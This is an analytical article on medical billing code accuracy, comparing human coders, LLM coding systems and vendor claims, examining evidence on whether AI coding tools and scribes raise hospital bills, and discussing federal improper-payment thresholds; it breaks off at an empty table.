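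Scores in a national coding contest were lower still. ICD10monitor's *National Coding Contest Raises Serious Industry Questions* reports that entrants in the 2018 round coded 4,471 real records with 57.5 percent accuracy overall. They reached the right DRG 72 percent of the time. Inpatient coders with more than 30 years' experience scored 77 percent, compared with 48.5 percent for those with less than five. The organiser, Central Learning, provides coding assessment and training, so it benefits when the industry thinks coders need more of both. Entrants chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

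Studies from other countries also found accuracy below the target. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* reports that coders at a Malaysian teaching hospital chose the right principal diagnosis in 340 of 445 cases, or 76.4 percent. It also cites a systematic review by Burns and colleagues, in which the median accuracy was 83.2 percent and the range was 50.5 to 97.8 percent. The range is wide partly because the studies counted different things, and it is much easier to get one principal diagnosis right than to assign 15 codes without an error.

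### When the experts disagree

All of these studies treat the reviewer's codes as correct. *Accuracy of CPT Evaluation and Management Coding by Family Physicians* (King, Sharp and Lipsky, 2001) incidentally tested that assumption. The researchers mailed six invented visit notes to family physicians in Illinois and compared the 205 completed replies with the codes chosen by five experts, each with at least 12 years' experience. The experts did not agree on every note, so the researchers used the majority's choice as the correct code.

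In King and colleagues' study, physicians coding fictional visit notes matched the experts on 52 percent of visits by established patients and 17 percent of visits by new ones. They mostly undercoded the established-patient visits and overcoded the new-patient visits, but the new-patient notes described fairly simple visits, which left more room for overcoding than for undercoding. The physicians earned nothing by choosing a higher code. King and colleagues hoped such data could establish a "natural error rate" to help distinguish fraud from mistakes caused by the difficulty of applying the rules.

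King then sent six notes to 300 certified coding specialists. The 136 who replied agreed on the code 58.7 percent of the time overall, and between 50 and 70 percent of the time on individual notes, PsychiatryOnline reported. Only 7 percent agreed on all the test cases, according to ICD10monitor's *The Fundamental Flaws of Extrapolation in Government Healthcare Auditing*. A psychiatrist who chaired a professional committee on coding objected that fewer than half of the specialists had replied, and that a mailed survey cannot ensure that everyone understands the task the same way. Bentley and colleagues (2002) found a similar result with real emergency charts. They compared the coding agencies that one Michigan hospital system used and found only "poor to fair" agreement, according to *CPT-4 coding inconsistent; templates could help*.

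Recent results suggest that simpler rules haven't fixed this. In *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an expert at Oracle Health recoded 117 real outpatient visits under the current decision-making rules and disagreed with the professional coder's final billing code on 65 of them, or 56 percent.

Human coders also disagree about diagnosis codes. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had independently coded the same 110 public notes from outpatient visits. Of all the distinct codes that either team assigned, 73 percent appeared on both lists. After professional auditors removed every code that the note could not justify, agreement rose only to 77 percent. On one note the teams had no codes in common, yet the auditor accepted all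 four codes they had assigned. The teams had coded the patient's constipation with different degrees of precision, and only one team had coded the quadriplegia.

Some of these choices affect payment. When two conditions equally explain a hospital admission, the guidelines let the coder list either as the principal diagnosis. Rose Dunn, a former president of AHIMA, writes in ICD10monitor's *Intrigued by Coding Accuracy* that most organisations choose the one that pays better, and that payers often reverse the order to their own advantage. A payer's auditor and a hospital's auditor could therefore report different error rates for the same records without either making a mistake.

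A break-even calculation compares the software's error rate with the human error rate, which is meaningful only if the same reviewer measured both using the same rules. The organization deploying the software usually chooses the reviewer and the rules.

### Tests of language models

Shing and colleagues, who work at Amazon, also ran a recent test of software. They gave notes to Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, and scored its diagnosis codes with F1, a measure that penalises both missing and extra codes. If the reference lists three codes and the model lists four, two of them right, the model has found 67 percent of the correct codes and 50 percent of its own codes are correct, which gives an F1 score of 57.

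They then ran the test again with a description of how the people who assigned the reference codes worked. A language model wrote the description after reading a sample of notes those people had already coded and rating their coding habits on ten scales. One scale runs from coding only the main complaint to coding every documented problem, and another runs from choosing the lowest defensible visit level to choosing the highest supportable one.

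| Notes and reference codes | F1, plain prompt | F1, with the coders' habits described |
|---|---|---|
| Public outpatient notes, first team | 47.7 | 69.6 |
| Public outpatient notes, second team | 45.8 | 65.9 |
| Outpatient conversation summaries | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 |
| Hospital discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 |

The two human teams' 73 percent overlap equals an F1 of roughly 84, so even with the description, the model was further from either team than the teams were from each other. But about half of the apparent gap disappeared without any retraining, so much of what looked like error was a difference in policy. Instructions could also lower the model's scores, which fell by 10 to 21 points when the researchers told it to code as aggressively as possible on every scale. A deployer that writes these instructions is choosing a coding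 policy, and can raise or lower the bill while keeping many of the codes defensible.

The hospital notes were the exception. The coders who produced the reference codes had the patient's full record, but the model saw only a summary, so it could not have found some of the codes. *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports that on 500 hospital notes from the same collection, MIMIC-IV, GPT-5 scored below 49 percent on every diagnosis measure and below 15 percent on every procedure measure. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), which also uses MIMIC-IV, warns that a human expert must review every code before anyone deploys such a system.

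Training raises scores. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), a version of Llama 3 trained on synthetic notes improved from an F1 of 18 to 70 on exact diagnosis codes, and reached 86 when it only had to find the right broad category. The test notes were also synthetic, so the results may not carry over to real notes. Narrowing the task also helps. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models had an F1 above 80 when choosing among codes that a search engine had retrieved for 437 short clinical phrases in Portuguese. Billing from a full note is harder because the software must first decide which problems to code.

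Nassar and colleagues tested their Oracle system against a commercial product at assigning visit levels to 99 real visits. The Oracle system was about 36 percentage points more accurate than the commercial product, which did slightly worse than a single simple prompt. The results table gives accuracy only as a difference from that prompt, so it doesn't show how often any system was right. The same expert labelled the development and test cases, which favoured a system tuned to that expert's judgement.

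*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2024) shaped opinion on the subject. Nassar and colleagues cite it as evidence that models perform worse than human coders when they are given only text and code descriptions and must generate the codes. Developers have since largely stopped working that way. The system in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) proposes codes, looks up their neighbours in the official hierarchy and then checks which ones fit the note, because wrong codes often belong to the same family as the right ones. Oracle's system runs the model three times, takes a majority vote and applies the final billing rules with ordinary software. The 2024 finding still describes plain prompting fairly well, at least for diagnoses, where Opus 4.8 averaged only 42 that way. It does not describe complete systems well, and models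 stronger than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 are now on sale.

### What vendors report

Vendors' figures are much higher than any of these. The developer's figure of more than 95 percent that GAO relayed came from a hospital deployment, not a test on public notes, and GAO warns that few independent studies of such tools exist. *What is autonomous coding*, by Solventum, the company that took over 3M's healthcare business, reports an industry consensus that autonomous coding must reach 95 percent because that is the standard for human coders. Most human coders miss that target when someone else recodes their work.

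The vendors' figures and the academic ones could both be correct. F1 scores on public notes measure agreement with codes assigned by outside coders, whereas a vendor can adapt its product to one hospital's rules before anyone audits it. The vendor may also count errors by code instead of by claim, which makes the same mistakes look rarer, as in the example of the ten emergency claims. CombineHealth, a vendor, says its competitors do this, and adds that AHIMA considers accuracy rates hard to compare because organisations calculate them differently.

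The most important difference is that a vendor can choose which claims to count.

### How a cut-off becomes an automation rate

Autonomous coding products send out only the claims on which the software's confidence is above a cut-off, and leave the rest to human coders. The share above the cut-off is the automation rate. Computer scientists call such a system a selective classifier. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the usual way to judge one, which is to plot its accuracy against its coverage (the share of cases it answers) at every possible cut-off.

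*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives a stark example from a model that classified hospital cases. This is not a billing task, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Cut-off | Share of cases automated | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong cases sent out, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% | 6,520 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | about 820 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | about 110 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | about 20 |
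| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | about 1 |

Every row describes the same model, which is wrong about two cases in three overall. Its developer could truthfully advertise 93 percent accuracy if the model handled only 3 percent of cases. Coding products presumably do far better, but a buyer cannot tell how much better from an accuracy figure without also knowing the automation rate.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a statistical method for choosing the cut-off. Someone sets a target accuracy and an acceptable chance of missing it, tests the software on cases with known answers, and places the cut-off where even a pessimistic estimate of accuracy meets the target. The method's guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the test cases, so the software needs a new test when the codes change or clinicians change how they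 write notes. A person must still choose the target. They can calculate one with the routing formula, but the result depends on whose costs they include.

Vendors' public documents reveal little about who sets the confidence cut-off. Solventum defines autonomous coding as producing a "confident final code set" but gives no number for "confident". Geretz advises hospitals to agree on a measure of accuracy with their compliance staff before they choose a vendor, and to read accuracy alongside automation and exception rates. That is good advice, but it does not include asking where the cut-off is or who can move it. In one case that Solventum describes, the hospital's side made the rule. The organisation trained its emergency coders not to review the software's codes if they met certain criteria, but the coders still clicked "accept" on every record, so on paper a human had approved each one.

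The terms of a contract can lead to a higher or lower cut-off for automating claims. A vendor that promises 95 percent accuracy on automated claims can keep its promise by raising the cut-off and automating fewer claims. If the hospital pays per automated claim, or chose the product to cut its coding staff, both sides have a reason to lower it. A hospital that wants to limit errors would need the contract to cover the accuracy measure, the automation rate and the right to change the cut-off, because fixing only one of these leaves the vendor free to adjust the others.

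### Comparing easy claims with all claims

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 claims, 700 easy and 300 hard. Its human coders get 98 percent of the easy claims right and 80 percent of the hard ones, or 92.6 percent overall. It then buys software that codes the easy claims with 96 percent accuracy.

| | Easy claims (700) | Hard claims (300) | All claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans code everything | 98% | 80% | 92.6% | 74 |
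| Software codes the easy claims | 96% | 80% | 91.2% | 88 |

The software makes twice as many errors as the hospital's coders did on the claims it handles. The vendor can still say that it is more accurate, 96 percent against 92.6, because the coders' figure also includes the hard claims. Once the coders see only the hard claims, their measured accuracy drops from 92.6 to 80 percent, although their work is no worse. A manager who doesn't notice why it dropped may conclude that the software should take over more of the work.

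The hospital might still be right to buy the software. At the costs used for the break-even rate, $5 saved per automated claim and $100 in total costs per error, the software saves $3,500 and its 14 extra errors cost all parties a combined $1,400. The hospital could not have worked this out from either of the vendor's percentages.

A fair test would have human coders recode a random sample of the automated claims without seeing the software's codes, as the inspector general's reviewers did with hospital codes from 1988. A second expert would then judge both sets of codes without knowing which came from the software. GAO's briefing gives the developer's figure without an automation rate or a score for human coders on the same claims, so we can't tell from it whether those five hospitals now send out more wrong codes than before.

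## Errors that raise the bill

If a hospital follows the break-even arithmetic, it will look harder for missed diagnoses than for unsupported ones, so its coding intensity should rise over the years.

Coding intensity in American hospitals and clinics has risen for more than a decade. Insurers blame software for the latest part of the rise and regard much of it as overcoding. Hospitals and software vendors answer that coders used to leave out conditions that patients had. Bills would grow under either explanation, so their size can't show which is right.

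### Severity rose before the new software

Long before hospitals had language models, they were coding Medicare patients as increasingly sick. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) cite the HHS inspector general's finding of a sustained trend towards higher-severity stays between 2014 and 2019, many of them vulnerable to inappropriate payment. They also cite a study of 2012 to 2016 in which stays with major complications became more common and payments rose, although disease severity did not. Coders produced those increases by searching charts and laboratory results by hand.

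Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two thirds of growth in highest intensity*, studied hospital stays in five states and linked up to two thirds of the growth in the most severe category to upcoding. They define upcoding more broadly than most people do, as any systematic practice of documenting patients at a higher severity level, even when the higher level is accurate. The two-thirds figure therefore measures a change in coding habits, and an unknown share of that change is errors.

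Visit codes also shifted toward higher levels. Trilliant Health reports in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* that the share of emergency visits billed as 99284 rose from 32.5 percent in 2018 to 39.6 percent in 2023. If all the additional 99284s would previously have been billed as 99283s, the change adds about $3.46 to the average physician fee for an emergency visit at this year's Medicare rates. In physicians' offices, the share of visits billed as 99214, the second-highest code for a returning patient, rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent.

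Insurers' own coding shifts towards higher-paying codes when the insurer collects the money. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), MedPAC reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, and the Justice Department settled upcoding allegations against one insurer in March 2026.

### Blue Cross patients from 2022 to 2025

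Wennberg and colleagues' study, published in March 2026, is the most detailed account of the recent rise. They wrote it for Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans across the country. They used commercial claims for hospital stays between 1 April 2022 and 31 March 2025, leaving out the first quarter of 2022 to limit the effect of COVID-19. They included only the types of stay that have DRGs at more than one severity, and counted a stay as complex if its DRG reflected a complication or major complication.

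Wennberg and colleagues then compared the 10 percent of hospitals whose share of complex stays grew most with all the others. In a separate comparison, they looked at births and one diagnosis, acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. Its code counts as a complication, so it can raise the payment for a delivery. Severe cases need a blood transfusion, which claims record reliably.

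| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, top 10% of hospitals by growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births coded with anaemia, hospitals where the code grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with a transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Births coded with anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Births with a transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

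The top 10 percent of hospitals were bound to show a large rise, because Wennberg and colleagues picked them for having one. They also started below the other hospitals, as expected if they had been undercoding. But they overtook the others in the last quarter of 2023 and kept rising, which catching up alone would not explain.

Wennberg and colleagues conclude that these hospitals drove much of the overall increase, but that depends on how big they are. The increase at the other 90 percent of hospitals was 4.2 points, so if the top tenth were of average size, they would account for only about a quarter of the total increase.

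At the hospitals with the fastest growth, anaemia diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by 0.4 percentage points. One Blue Cross plan investigated a hospital system in its market that was among the largest outliers in the country. The share of the system's births coded with anaemia rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The plan's board-certified obstetrician reviewed maternity cases and found that fewer than 20 percent met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

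That audit is the study's only comparison of the codes with patients' records, and its best evidence of overcoding. If the reviewed cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the system's births truly involved the condition, and better coding could explain less than two points of the almost 21-point rise. However, the plan would benefit from a low figure, and Wennberg and colleagues do not give the number of cases or the criteria. The audit also implies a true rate well below the 8 percent that ordinary hospitals bill. Either this system's patients bled less than most, or the same obstetrician would have rejected many of the codes at ordinary hospitals too.

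### What the dollar estimates measure

Wennberg and colleagues used a case-mix calculation to estimate the cost of the rise in coding intensity. They took the total insurers paid in the later period and subtracted what the same stays would have cost if the split between complex and simple stays had not changed since the earlier period.

Suppose that insurers pay $16,000 for a complex stay and $10,000 for a simple one, and that the complex share rises from 50 to 54 percent. At the new split, 1,000 stays cost $13.24 million. At the old split they would have cost $13 million, so the calculation attributes $240,000 to coding intensity. It uses the same prices for both splits, so a general price increase does not affect the comparison. But the result would still be $240,000 if every added complication were real, because the method measures the change in the mix of stays and does not show whether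 software, sicker patients or better records caused it.

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that inpatient costs per member rose about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that coding intensity accounts for about 20 percent of that increase, or 1.8 percentage points. They estimate that the anaemia code cost $22 million over the study period, although the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same sum for one year. The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, gives a nationwide total of about $2.3 billion, with $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. The study covers only inpatient claims, so it does not show how the outpatient figure, more than 70 percent of the total, was calculated.

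The claims do not show which hospitals used AI, because a claim looks the same whether a person or a program chose the codes. Wennberg and colleagues attach lists of vendors' press releases and point out that the timing fits. The association looked at hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI and found one whose complexity rating rose 6.7 percent after the announcement, against 0.9 percent at others in its state. The association does not say how many disclosed users had no such increase.

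The timing of the increases doesn't match AI adoption as well as it first appears. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline period before significant AI adoption, but the top tenth of hospitals had already risen from 46.8 to 54.2 percent by the end of 2023, more than half of their total rise. In an autumn 2024 survey cited by the study, 45 percent of 43 non-profit respondents were testing or fully deploying autonomous coding, and 60 percent were doing the same with ambient scribes. If these tools reliably caused sharp increases, far more than a tenth of hospitals should have had one by early 2025. Digital Health Insights also judged that the research suggests a connection but is not definitive.

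### A second estimate in September

The association published a follow-up on 24 September 2026 that compared hospital bills from 2024 and 2025 with those from 2023 and found $942 million in additional costs, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, about 70 percent. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Diagnoses of anaemia also rose, again without an increase in transfusions. The $942 million can't be added to the March estimate of $663 million because the two use different baselines and cover overlapping months.

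The follow-up proposes a mechanism. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the association wrote that such secondary diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to find. A coder with 30 charts to finish might pass over one slightly abnormal blood test that a program reading every result would catch.

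The association's officials were more careful than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role". Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but considered technology-enabled upcoding more likely. She reasoned that two similar hospitals treating similar patients should not diverge. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't show which hospital is coding correctly.

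Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that coders had missed before, but that some raise the payment without making any difference to the patient's care. For example, a patient may have a mildly abnormal acid level that is documented in the record. An auditor would pass the code, and the insurer would pay more for the same treatment. In that case the hospital has made no error, and the fault lies in a payment rule based on the assumption that patients with more diagnoses cost more to treat.

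Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC named providers' AI documentation tools among the largest drivers of next year's medical costs. Labour and supplies still add more, according to Fortune (2026).

### Scribes and office visits

For office visits, the tool is usually an ambient scribe. Trilliant Health used national claims data to track the share of visits billed at one of the two highest levels in six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes.

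| Health system | Returning patients, 2018 | Returning patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

All six systems billed a larger share of visits at higher levels, but Trilliant Health included no systems without scribes for comparison, and its data begin years before most scribes were in use. The rules for office visits also changed in 2021, much as the emergency rules did two years later, except that total time can also set the level of an office visit. Trilliant Health's national figures suggest how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The share of visits to physicians' offices billed as 99214 rose 6.5 points nationally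 between 2018 and 2023. The six systems gained 7 to 12 points among returning patients, but that gain covers two codes and one more year.

Trilliant Health also compared 2021 with 2024, two years when the new rules applied. The share of returning patients' visits that were high-level rose in every diagnostic category. It rose from 46.6 to 62.9 percent for "factors influencing health status", but only from 33.1 to 35.0 percent for ear diseases. The rule change can explain this later rise only if physicians took several years to adjust to it.

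The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) provides a better comparison. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million outpatient visits there between January 2023 and April 2025. Of 1,565 physicians, 698 adopted an AI scribe and 867 did not. Holmgren and colleagues subtracted the change in non-adopters' billing from the change in each adopter's billing over the same weeks, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a new rule.

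Adopters billed 1.81 more of Medicare's relative value units a week, worth $3,044 a year per physician at 2025 rates. They saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit, worth about $1.29. UCSF reported 5.8 percent more units and 2.8 percent more visits, so about half of the added revenue came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per visit.

Payers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes but is weak evidence about overcoding, since a payer that sees only the claim has no reason to refuse a plausible code one level too high. Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level visit codes only in October 2025, after the study ended. Holmgren and colleagues list other limits: they studied a single health system, the physicians chose whether to adopt, and they could not tell from the data whether the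 added units reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

A larger study at five academic health centres found a smaller gain. Scribe users saw about one more patient every two weeks, which brought in $167 a month per clinician, according to the Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026). That sum comes from the additional visits, so it doesn't show whether the scribes also changed the codes.

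*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) found a much larger effect at an academic health network that gave physicians access at different times to Abridge, a leading scribe. Productivity rose by about 20 percent, measured in work units, the part of the fee that reflects the physician's own effort. Physicians saw five or six more patients a month and billed about three more visits at the two highest levels.

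Aslim and colleagues conclude that the additional high-level visits reflect care that physicians delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. But a more complete note can also raise the code for a visit in which the care was unchanged, so this reasoning doesn't show which happened. A simpler possible explanation is the increase in total visits. At the six systems in Trilliant Health's study, more than half of all visits were already at the top two levels by 2024. At that rate, five or six more visits would include about three high-level ones even if nobody coded differently.

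### What vendors promise

Vendors sell many of these tools on the revenue they bring in. Wennberg and colleagues collected claims from vendors' marketing and press releases:

| Vendor | Product | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ambience Healthcare | Scribe | $13,000 more per clinician per year |
| Ambience Healthcare | Scribe, at John Muir Health | 4% increase in coding complexity |
| SmarterDx | Review of hospital records before billing | 5:1 return on day one |
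| SmarterDx | Same, at McLaren Health Care | $11.3 million a year |
| SmarterDx | Same, at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences | $5.3 million a year |
| Arintra | Autonomous coding, at Mercyhealth | 5.1% more revenue |

Ambience's $13,000 is more than four times what Holmgren and colleagues measured at UCSF. A vendor can base its figure on its most successful customers, and Ambience's may include savings or contracts that the UCSF study did not count. Either way, the $13,000 is a poor guide to what an average clinic should expect.

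Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, argue that vendors now sell scribes on revenue because Doximity, an online network for physicians, gives its scribe away. A vendor that charges must offer something beyond the transcript, such as notes that support higher codes and fuller lists of diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with a scribe. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage payments increased by 14 percent per visit. The share of returning patients' visits that Riverside billed at level four also rose by 4 percentage points, according to Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*.

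Buyers are asking for scribes that increase coding intensity. Mac Boyter, a research director at the health technology research firm KLAS, told reporters about a chief medical information officer who first called scribes "magic" for bringing joy back to medicine but now wants "coding uplift" from them. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute said that investors, insurers and providers all agree in private that scribes increase coding intensity.

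A 5:1 return on investment can include revenue from diagnoses that the record doesn't support as well as from those that coders had missed, because both count as new revenue when the hospital bills them. A hospital that judges the software by that figure will treat an unsupported code as a success unless a payer rejects it. It can therefore end up with a high tolerance for overcoding without any manager having chosen one.

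### The hospitals' case

King and colleagues' test of family physicians showed that the undercoding hospitals describe does occur with returning patients. Bobby DuPre, a medical information chief at the hospital group FMOL Health, says that burnt-out clinicians often write only enough to justify a level 3 visit, when a full note would support level 4 or 5. Trilliant Health says fear of the False Claims Act is another reason for coding low. Vendors likewise say their products correct years of under-documentation, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

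Critics also object to using transfusions to test whether an anaemia diagnosis is valid. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association said in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or observation, and that the "absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis." RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* also questions the assumption. The critics are right that a woman can have the condition without needing blood, which explains why most women with the code had no transfusion. But it doesn't explain why use of the code tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

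Undercoding could explain part of that difference. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals billed about five anaemia codes for every transfusion, compared with about seven at the other hospitals, which suggests that the fast-growing hospitals were missing cases. By 2025 they billed ten. If they had only caught up with the other hospitals' practice, their anaemia rate would have been about 9 percent, given their transfusion rate of 1.2 percent. By that rough estimate, a little over half of the rise from 4.0 to 12.3 percent was catching up and the rest went beyond normal practice. The calculation uses rounded figures and assumes that the other hospitals code correctly.

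The American Hospital Association mainly argues that patients are sicker. The population is ageing, chronic disease is spreading, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the harder ones. These trends are plausible, and the last would raise the share of complex hospital stays even if no patient's condition changed. As evidence, the association cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals calculate the index from their own DRGs, so more aggressive coding would also raise it, and the rise can't show that patients became sicker. The insurers' case-mix calculation errs in the other direction by attributing any increase in complexity to coding.

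Sicker patients are also a poor explanation for the largest outliers. One system's maternity anaemia rate rose eightfold in two years, while other hospitals in its market saw nothing similar. An ageing population would affect neighbouring hospitals about equally and has little to do with births.

Hospitals that buy similar products for the same reason, under the same payment rules, can independently drift toward overcoding without any conspiracy. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems, which may be true of deliberate fraud. The software's settings also affect which codes it assigns. When Shing and colleagues described different coding habits to a language model, its codes changed.

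The insurers have their own reasons for promoting these findings, since they pay the bills and negotiate rates with the same hospitals, and some of them have begun cutting high-level codes automatically. HealthLeaders warned hospital billing managers that the March report shows how payers may present the issue in their own favour. The American Hospital Association adds that several insurers that complain about providers' coding have told investors or the government that their own members are getting sicker. This makes the insurers less credible, but it is not evidence that the hospitals' codes are accurate.

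### How to tell a correction from an overcharge

An audit could separate the explanations by looking for errors in both directions. Reviewers would again recode a random sample blind, this time with records from before and after a hospital adopted the software, without knowing which period each came from. They would count supported diagnoses the hospital had left out and billed diagnoses the record did not support. A matching sample from hospitals without the software would show how these errors changed without it.

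| If bills rose because | Supported diagnoses left out | Unsupported diagnoses billed |
|---|---|---|
| the software found what coders had missed | fewer | no change |
| the software added codes without support | no change | more |
| patients were sicker | no change | no change |

Suppose that 80 of every 1,000 mothers at a hospital have anaemia, and that coding software raises the number coded for it from 40 to 123. If the original 40 codes were correct and the new total includes all 80 real cases, the software added 40 correct codes and 43 unsupported ones. An insurer that audited only the 123 billed codes would find that 35 percent were wrong, but would not see that the hospital had previously failed to bill for 40 real cases. A hospital that counted only missed diagnoses would find that the software had eliminated them, and would overlook the 43 unsupported codes.

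Reviewers would need to agree on the clinical criteria before starting, since the 20 percent figure in the Blue Cross plan's audit depends entirely on them. For anaemia, they could use the drop in haemoglobin (the protein in red blood cells) after delivery. They would also need evidence besides the note, because if a scribe wrongly recorded that the doctor had discussed the patient's kidney disease, a reviewer reading only the note would find the code supported. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. Trilliant Health says scribes already create the evidence for such audits. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, and a payer's audit usually comes much later.

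Two cheaper checks would need only the hospital's own data. The first is to count how often the software removes a code. Most DRG errors in the inspector general's first national review led to overpayments, so if that pattern held, software that corrected errors in both directions would have lowered hospitals' total bills. The same software would raise bills for office visits by returning patients, which the physicians in King's study mostly undercoded. The second is to compare how often the software adds diagnoses that change the payment with how often it adds diagnoses that don't. A tool that simply produces fuller records should add both at similar rates. If it mostly adds diagnoses that raise the payment, somebody has designed or adjusted it to find revenue, although each code would still need checking to see whether it was wrong.

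Randomising which physicians or wards get the software first would make these comparisons more convincing, and Holmgren and colleagues call for randomised studies of scribes. None of the studies that insurers, hospitals and vendors are arguing over includes a two-sided audit. The closest, the Blue Cross plan's review of one hospital system, checked only whether the women had the anaemia, not whether the hospital had missed it in anyone else.

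## Error thresholds in government audits

Some federal audit rules set the error rate a programme or provider may reach before somebody must act. Congress set a limit of 10 percent for whole programmes. The health department's inspector general set a 5 percent trigger for companies that had settled fraud cases. Medicare's instructions to its audit contractors allow far higher rates before the harshest remedy becomes available.

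### The 10 percent limit for whole programmes

A federal programme breaks the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 if it reports an improper payment rate of 10 percent or more, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The limit dates from 2010. Senator Tom Carper and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Improper Payments Elimination and Recovery Act* (2010) in July 2009 to "prevent the loss of billions in taxpayer dollars".

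Traditional Medicare is well below the compliance limit. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) reports an improper payment rate of 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, the ninth year in a row below the limit. Including Medicare Advantage and the drug benefit, improper payments total $56.7 billion, according to MedPAC (2026).

Those figures imply that traditional Medicare's rate covers about $440 billion in payments, so the programme could have paid out more than $43 billion improperly and still complied. Head Start, the federal preschool programme, failed to comply with a rate of 10.29 percent on a far smaller budget. The limit ignores the size of the programme and who loses when a payment is wrong, so it can't reflect harm. It doesn't reflect the cost of auditing either, since checking a hospital stay and checking a preschool grant are different jobs. Ten percent looks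 like a round number that Congress could apply to every programme.

A programme's average error rate can also mask a high rate in one category. *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025*, from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, gives a rate of 11.8 percent for skilled nursing facilities, down from 17.2 percent the year before. The limit doesn't apply to these facilities separately.

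Agencies that exceed the limit face mild consequences. Each agency's inspector general reports every year on whether the agency complied, and the U.S. Code's *§ 3353. Compliance* lists the recipients, including a Senate committee and the head of GAO. After three years of failure, the agency must propose changes to the law that would bring the programme into compliance. HHS OIG's *Department of Health and Human Services Met Many Requirements* (2026), an audit by Ernst & Young for the inspector general, counts fiscal 2025 as the fifth consecutive year of failure for three HHS programmes. HHS publishes no error rate for one of them, cash assistance for poor families, because it says the law does not let it make states take part in the measurement.

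Programmes must also set targets for reducing their rates, and HHS set some of its targets above the rates it already had.

| Programme | Rate, fiscal 2024 | Target for 2025 | Rate, fiscal 2025 | Target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
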